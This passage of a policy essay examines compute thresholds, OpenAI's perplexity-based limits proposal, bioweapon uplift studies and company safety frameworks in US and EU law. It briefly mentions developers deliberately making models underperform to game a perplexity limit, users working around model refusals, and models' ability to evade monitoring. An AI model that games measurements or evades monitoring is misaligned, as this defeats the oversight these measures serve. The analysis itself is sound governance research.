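In a little over two years, the compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold as well as the American one. By late 2026, a developer could build 27 such models for the price of the original, and neither threshold would cover any of them. A threshold that decayed at the same rate would now be at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The drawback is that it would also cover many more developers, including some with little money, because no threshold can keep covering a fixed level of danger and also keep exempting everyone with a small budget.

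Training-compute thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses while in use. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the same model often does better when it is given more computation at that stage.

Sara Hooker, a co-author of the white paper, made a broader case in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluding that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so anyone who sets a threshold is overestimating how well we can predict which abilities appear at which scale. The essay isn't clearly a change of mind, because Hooker and her co-authors didn't all endorse every claim in the white paper, and its appendix is nearly as doubtful about prediction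 as she is. The white paper's threshold got into law without those doubts.

The usual defence of a compute threshold is that it is used as a filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and what to do about them then depends on tests of the models. I think this answers part of the objection.

If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to do some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because there may then be no law requiring anyone to test it. Efficiency gains cause the filter to miss more dangerous models each year.

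### Perplexity from scratch

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a high probability, it did well. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains the usual way of scoring this, which is called surprisal:

surprisal = −log2(probability the model gave to the real token)

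A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with 1/4 has 2 bits, one with 1/16 has 4 bits, and one with a probability of 1 has 0 bits. The average surprisal over a long text is the cross-entropy, also called the pretraining loss or log-perplexity. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16 have a total surprisal of 8 bits and an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 to the power of that average, here 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

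Developers compute this score anyway, because pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower it. They also measure it on held-out text, which the model never saw in training, to see whether the model has learned something general.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity scores and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) adds that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is common in machine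 learning, perplexity itself fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Most of the fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

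Outsiders can't check these figures. OpenAI measured 13 models on a dataset drawn from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

### A limit instead of a trigger

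Pachocki's proposal goes further than any compute threshold now in law. Today, when a model crosses 10^26 FLOP, its developer has to file reports or publish a framework. Under Pachocki's "common limits", developers would promise not to pass a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He doesn't say where the first limit should be.

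Perplexity does deal with the efficiency problem. A developer that finds a better algorithm gets a lower perplexity from the same computation, so the improvement counts toward a perplexity limit but not toward a compute limit. Perplexity is also fairly predictable. Anderljung and colleagues cite research showing that developers can forecast a model's loss from the resources they plan to use. Jared Kaplan, listed first on that research, later wrote Anthropic's reply to Pachocki.

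But the same passage in the white paper warns that loss on the training objective was "an unreliable predictor" of how a model would do on individual tasks. Pachocki concedes that he doesn't know what the capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. So perplexity is a better measure of capability than the rough one it replaces, but judging danger from capability is still guesswork.

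Scores are also hard to compare between companies, though this problem is probably solvable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each need 900 bits to record the same passage. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, they score 0.9 and 0.6 bits per token, even though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared test dataset.

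Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. Companies want their models to score well on ordinary benchmarks, but a perplexity limit would give them a reason to make their models score badly, which is much easier. Their example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes the average surprisal infinite. The model gets the worst possible score, though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate training choices. They would want technical auditors to read the company's algorithms and datasets, and they note that Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to judge compliance.

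### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, the drawbacks are that loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning, that a developer can shift the number through its choice of training methods or test format, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

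There is strong evidence for the first drawback, and much of it comes from OpenAI's own models. These are the figures that oaoage gives for loss and for a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the industry had agreed in 2023 never to go below a loss of 0.90, OpenAI could still have released o1 and o3, the reasoning models that made the biggest advances in this group. It would have had to withhold GPT-4.5, which was less capable than either. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Mowshowitz similarly infers from OpenAI's curve that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years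 later, and that nearly all the progress in between therefore came from later stages of training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result also held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov stresses that it may not hold. Companies would also move staff and chips into whatever the limit didn't cover, so the real slowdown could well be smaller.

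Developers might also keep working on pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of discoveries that a company could use all at once if the limit were lifted or the company broke its promise. They would also like limits on algorithmic research. They still support Pachocki's proposal because they think even a temporary delay provides more time and companies could improve a weak standard later.

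OpenAI's leaders have begun to connect the idea to government policy. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that a discussion of perplexity could further the aims of the White House Accord, under which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up. If a perplexity limit enters the accord, its origin will be far easier to trace than that of the 10^26 threshold, because the proposal has a named author and a date. The proposal has also drawn detailed public criticism, including from a direct competitor, before any government has adopted it.

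Kaplan proposes using several measures together instead. According to oaoage, these would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers in question than FLOP or perplexity. They are also much harder for a regulator to check, since the company holds most of the evidence on how fast its research is going.

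## Uplift: measuring help towards biological and chemical weapons

Uplift is the extra help a model gives a person with a harmful task. It concerns one particular danger, unlike compute and perplexity, which describe a model as a whole regardless of how people use it. Executive Order 14110 describes a similar idea, lowering the barrier to weapons for non-experts, but doesn't explain how to measure it. Companies, think tanks and independent researchers have since tried to measure it with experiments on people.

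### What an uplift study measures

Uplift is how much a model helps someone, which can differ from how much the model knows. A model may answer questions about viruses better than a virologist and still be little use to a beginner, who may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, or may lack the manual skill to act on a right one. If the beginner could have found the same answer with a search engine, the model provides no uplift.

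Real-world risk depends on more than uplift. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of a guide for developers, points out that it also depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences. A model that doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon adds little danger if no novice tries or nobody can get the materials, while a much smaller uplift could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

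Most uplift studies are designed like a simple clinical trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores, or the ratio of their success rates.

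Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks. Participants may write a plan, answer questions about one stage of the work, or carry out safer laboratory procedures that require similar skills. NIST considers laboratory studies the most comprehensive, but they are the most expensive.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study that was, to the company's knowledge, the largest of this kind at the time. Of the 100 participants, 50 were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people had access to only the internet, and 25 also had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

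Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of an agent. Participants worked on paper, usually for 20 to 30 minutes per task. A Gryphon expert who did not know whether the participant had used the model scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and a second expert confirmed the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

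| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

There was no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty. The two cohorts used different models, so the experts' larger gains in the table don't necessarily mean that experts benefit more from AI than students do. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version, and some of them spent much of their time trying to get around its refusals.

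OpenAI compared the two groups on every measure, for every task and in both cohorts. With that many comparisons, a few differences will look significant by chance. The company therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance by the number of comparisons. No difference was significant at the stricter cut-off. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so made no correction.

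Readers interpreted these results very differently. OpenAI itself said that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* reported "a slight risk". A newsletter quoted in the blog post *OpenAI* (2024) went further, using the heading "GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low" and claiming that the model posed "negligible additional risk". Yet OpenAI wrote in its discussion section that the results indicate that the unrestricted model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

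The newsletter's reading is the least defensible, because a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. But the footnote doesn't prove that an effect exists either. Total accuracy is a natural choice for the main outcome, and if OpenAI had named it in advance, no correction would have been necessary. OpenAI didn't report doing so, and such corrections guard against choosing the main outcome after seeing the data. OpenAI also argued that standard statistics suit this problem badly, because they mainly protect against false alarms, while missing a real danger may do far more harm.

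### What 25 people per group can show

OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was large enough to detect "only very large effect sizes". A standard approximation shows how large:

smallest detectable difference ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the result is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person. The 1.96 comes from the standard two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, which means the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 25 people per group, the result is 2.8 × 0.283, or about 0.8 standard deviations. A difference that large means that the average participant with the model outscores almost 80% of those without it.

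Suppose scores on one task have a standard deviation of 2 points. The study could then reliably detect a gain of 1.6 points. A true gain of 0.88 points would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time, and the study would need about 80 people per group instead of 25 to detect it reliably.

OpenAI's test differed from this in two ways. It was one-sided, looking only for improvement, which lowers the detectable difference to about 0.7 standard deviations. It also corrected for multiple comparisons, which raises the detectable difference to about 1.1 if the correction covered all 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two cohorts. A model could therefore have given substantial help on any one task without producing a significant result.

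### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The safeguards make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't needed these safeguards, but the company expected its next models to come closer to the threshold.

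Anthropic's policy requires the stricter safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. The second condition applied to Opus 4, so the announcement didn't mean that Anthropic had found dangerous uplift. NBC DFW reported that the company hadn't determined whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic later described the decision as precautionary, because it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds.

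Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 reports evidence including expert red-teaming, virology questions and a trial of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* cites Kaplan as saying that, in internal tests, Opus 4 had advised novices better than earlier models had.

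Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the acquisition trial in more detail. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. For groups of that size, the formula above gives a smallest detectable difference of 1.25 to 1.4 standard deviations, so the trial could establish only a very large uplift and rule out very little. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, listed no such trial for the six other companies it assessed, though OpenAI, one of the six, had run its larger study the year before.

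Epoch AI reviewed the companies' biological tests and concluded that they weren't strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, mainly because the tests revealed little either way. Epoch AI also thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions. That seems right, because Anthropic's rule required evidence of safety, which was also missing.

OpenAI soon took a similar position. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk class for biology in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards.

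### A trial in a real laboratory

Epoch AI had suggested that only physical uplift studies were likely to settle the objection that hands-on work, not a lack of information, stops amateurs. The largest public study of this type, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran that summer with 153 participants who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers, most of them at the group Active Site, gave them goals but no protocols or help.

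Seventy-six participants had the internet without AI, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
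| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 |

On the main outcome, four people with models succeeded and five without them, so there was no sign of uplift. But success was so rare that the trial had little power to detect a difference. If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, the rate with models would have to triple, to about 20%, for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

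The other results point towards a modest benefit. Only one comparison in the table, cell culture among regular attenders, was clearly significant, but participants with models got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The pooled estimate of 1.42 has a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect on the chance of success in a typical task, or even lowered it, but they probably didn't triple it. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

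The participants' opinions are a useful check on benchmark scores. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. The models were good at step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often wrong when a task needed specialised analysis, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them.

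The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and their successors are much more capable. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't crossed its higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Hong and colleagues' results don't contradict these judgements, because the results concern older models and a threshold of actual laboratory success.

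### From company studies to public guidance

NIST's guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is the best place to look for borrowing from industry reports because it lists its sources. NIST wrote it in response to Executive Order 14110 and has published two drafts.

The first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in July 2024, advised developers to compare a model with the other tools an attacker could use, which is the basic idea of uplift. It cited a RAND study and an academic paper for this point. It had no section on uplift studies and did not cite OpenAI's. It did cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, for lists of threats. For the publication of test results, it cited OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and Anthropic's model card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

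The government's second draft, six months later, added detailed advice on uplift studies and cited OpenAI's unreviewed study twice. The first citation lists it, alongside RAND's, as an example of a study that follows the whole path to a weapon on paper. The second supports mapping a model's abilities onto the steps of such a path.

The wording suggests that NIST's drafters took more from OpenAI than they cited. NIST advises experts to grade accuracy as well as "completeness, time-to-completion, innovation, and detection avoidance". All except detection avoidance are among OpenAI's five measures. Innovation is an unusual thing to grade in a safety test, so coincidence is unlikely.

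| Public text | Company document | What it is used for | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2024 draft | Four companies' safety frameworks | Lists of threats | Documented |
| NIST, 2024 draft | OpenAI and Anthropic system or model cards | Publishing test results | Documented |
| NIST, 2025 draft | OpenAI's 2024 study | Design of uplift studies; steps towards a weapon | Documented |
| NIST, 2025 draft | OpenAI's 2024 study | Measures for expert grading | Textual |
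| NIST, 2025 draft | OpenAI's system card for o1 | Claim that leading models often match experts on simpler tasks | Documented |
| NIST, 2025 draft | Anthropic's updated safety framework | Forecasting gains from better tools | Documented |
| EU Code of Practice | None named for uplift studies | Example of an acceptable evaluation | Parallel |

NIST's drafters did not simply copy OpenAI's method. They recommended samples large enough to give clear error bounds, participants whose skills match those of the supposed attacker, and enough time for a realistic attempt. OpenAI's study had too small a sample to meet this standard and arguably gave participants too little time. For the claim that models match experts, the drafters cited the government's own tests as well as OpenAI's system card. They also cited a published critique of OpenAI's weapons tests. Industry also contributed through consultation.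 The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft, though its announcement doesn't list them.

This borrowing is well documented but has little legal force. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) describes the guidance as voluntary, and the draft was open for comment until March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind it. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) described the draft as still active in August 2025.

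The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* matters more to companies, since they can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess four specified risks, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons. The Code lists uplift studies without naming a source. By July 2025 its drafters could have taken the idea from OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND or NIST, so its similarity to any one company's work does not show that they took it from that company.

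### How the design can decide the result

A rule that refers to uplift leaves important choices, such as what the control group can use, to whoever designs the study. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it doubles novices' success rate. In an imaginary trial, 50% of novices succeed with the new model and 25% with the internet alone, so the model crosses the threshold. If the control group can also use last year's model, its success rate might be 40%. The ratio then falls to 1.25 and the new model stays below the threshold, although it is as helpful as before.

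Either baseline can be reasonable. OpenAI disqualified anyone in the control group who used generative AI, including AI features in search engines, and Hong and colleagues blocked language models altogether. This comparison is right for measuring how much AI has added to the danger overall. A company deciding whether to release one more model may prefer to compare it with what is already available, but that baseline can miss the cumulative effect of small increases. If five successive models each raise the success rate by a quarter, together they will triple it, even though no single model doubles it.

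The choice of participants matters because a task can be too easy or too hard to show uplift. Experts who already score 9 out of 10 can't improve much, and complete beginners may fail with or without help, as nearly everyone did on the main outcome in the laboratory trial. NIST also recommends looking at the highest scorers, since a model that greatly helps a few talented people may barely change the average. A threshold therefore needs to specify whose uplift counts. Anthropic's threshold refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, which could include both a first-year engineering student and a biology graduate, who may need quite different kinds of help.

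The choice of proxy task may affect the result most. On a written task, a participant can score well with a plan that would fail in the laboratory. Even within a single laboratory trial, the ratios in the table range from 0.79 to 1.42 depending on the outcome measured. A company that wanted to report no uplift could emphasise completion of all the core tasks, while a critic could point to cell culture or the intermediate steps. Naming the main outcome in advance prevents such selection within one study, but the company still chooses which task to study.

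The effect of a small sample depends on who bears the burden of proof. If safeguards apply only after a study finds significant uplift, a small study makes release more likely, because it will usually find none. A small study favours caution when safeguards apply unless the company can rule out dangerous uplift, as under Anthropic's policy. NIST's draft calls for samples "sufficient to rule out concerning effect sizes", which puts the burden on the developer, but it gives no figure for a concerning effect. A year earlier, OpenAI had also lacked a threshold, writing that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

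## Company safety frameworks in commitments and law

An uplift study affects a model's release only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to each possible result. The leading AI companies set out these decisions in their safety frameworks. Since 2024 governments have wanted every large developer to have a framework, first as a voluntary promise and later as a legal duty, but they have mostly let the companies choose the thresholds.

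### How a framework works

A safety framework names a dangerous capability, a way of testing for it, a threshold, and the safeguards a company must have in place once a model crosses the threshold.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy divided models into AI Safety Levels. A model reached level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks did, or if it showed some ability to act autonomously. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy also specified details of the testing, including the size of the safety margin.

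The closest tier in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users can bypass them, and rewards for people who find ways around them. The policy no longer names a test, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

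OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed in a similar way. The beta version, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", rated models low, medium, high or critical for each type of risk. OpenAI would rate a model high for weapons risk if it enabled someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. It would release a model only if the model rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines high biological and chemical capability as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI can release a model with this capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

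OpenAI's previous framework ruled out releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. Fortune (2025) described this as ruling out any model that presented more than a "medium risk", which makes the change sound bigger than it was. Still, the old rule required safeguards good enough to bring the rating down to medium, and the new one has no such benchmark. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version's structure but objected that its sections on safeguards don't specify any level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment".

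The companies had some good reasons to move from fixed tests towards judgement. In a review of the RSP's first year (available on its website; Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required, and it had no technique for predicting such a margin with confidence.

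### From Seoul to state law

According to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*, 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They would "set out thresholds" at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", with input from their home governments where appropriate. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic's promise to pause expresses the same idea in different words, so the text alone shows only a parallel between the two.

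The safety chapter of the European Code, published in July 2025, turned the promise into a procedure. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define "measurable" tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The drafters did more than copy the companies' lists, since OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories three months before the Code made manipulation a mandatory risk.

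New York at first went further than any of these. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, required a written safety protocol. It also banned a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the developer had followed its own protocol.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to change it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm analysis, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced almost all of its text with that of California's law. The new version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework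 to cover the same ten topics as California's. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The amendments also removed the ban on unreasonable risk and the clause on distilled models.

California had already retreated in the same way. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Its successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure instead.

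| Instrument | Operative words | Who sets the capability threshold | Maximum legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "set out thresholds" | The company, with outside advice | None |
| EU Code, 2025 | Tiers must be "measurable" | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | "shall not deploy" a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Nobody in advance; a court would judge the risk | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |
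| SB 53, 2025 | "write, implement, comply with" | The company | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | The same words as SB 53 | The company, subject to any state regulations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, gives the drafters' slightly different account, naming SB 1047, the AI Act and a report by academic experts as the bill's inspirations. The bill itself repeats a sentence from that report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). New York's amended law repeats most of that sentence, as well as California's finding that company frameworks were already "an industry best practice". The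 laws' basic idea therefore has a documented link to industry, but the clearest copying of wording is from academics and between legislatures.

### Copying a threshold or requiring one

None of these instruments copies a company's capability threshold. A law that did might ban the release of any model that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make a biological weapon, unless the developer had certain safeguards. Every developer would face the same threshold, and none could change it. But it would also preserve the company's mistakes. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's first policy in 2023, the law might now require developers to leave a sixfold safety margin that Anthropic couldn't reliably measure.

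SB 53 holds each large developer to its own framework. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task unaided and 15% can with a new model. One company's framework requires strict safeguards if a model doubles the success rate. A competitor's framework requires them only if at least half of novices succeed. If both companies release equally capable models without those safeguards, only the stricter company breaks the law, though the danger is the same.

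A law that penalizes companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, as California's does, gives them a reason to promise less. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argued in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that protecting only whistleblowers who report breaches of company policy would similarly "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies". California avoided that problem with whistleblowers by also protecting certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public.

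### When a company revises its framework

Anthropic rewrote the RSP on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The previous text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks at acceptable levels. The rewritten policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

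Anthropic reasons that safety depends on every developer, and that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model, can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

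If the RSP had been the framework that SB 53 required Anthropic to follow, releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards on 23 February would have broken the company's promise and therefore the law. The same release could have been legal from 24 February. Anthropic would have had 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but no official would have had to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The new framework would still have had to cover all ten topics, but it would not have had to include the old promise.

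Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from the RSP, to meet the law's requirements. It announced that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The February rewrite of the RSP therefore didn't by itself change the company's legal duty, which depends on what the compliance framework contains. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law.

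A company that keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it uses to comply with the law can experiment with the policy, or promise more than the law demands, without risking a fine each time it falls short. But the promises the public knows best may not be enforceable.

SB 53 partly constrains voluntary policies. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements made outside the compliance framework. California could sue a company that claimed to be running safeguards it had switched off, but the ban wouldn't apply if the company openly withdrew its promise to run them.

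The rewrite is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and other companies promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors were doing. Anthropic could argue that it has merely redefined its thresholds, since each company sets its own, but the promise does little to constrain a company that can redefine it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

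Revising a framework has different consequences under the other rules. A signatory to the European Code must send the AI Office its updated framework within five business days and explain what changed and why. The office can then ask whether the new tiers are adequate. Under the original RAISE Act, rewriting the protocol would have made less difference, because the ban on unreasonable risk didn't depend on what the company promised in it.

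### What counts as a catastrophe

Companies and legislators have both had to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic, and the figures they chose are easy to compare.

| Document | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
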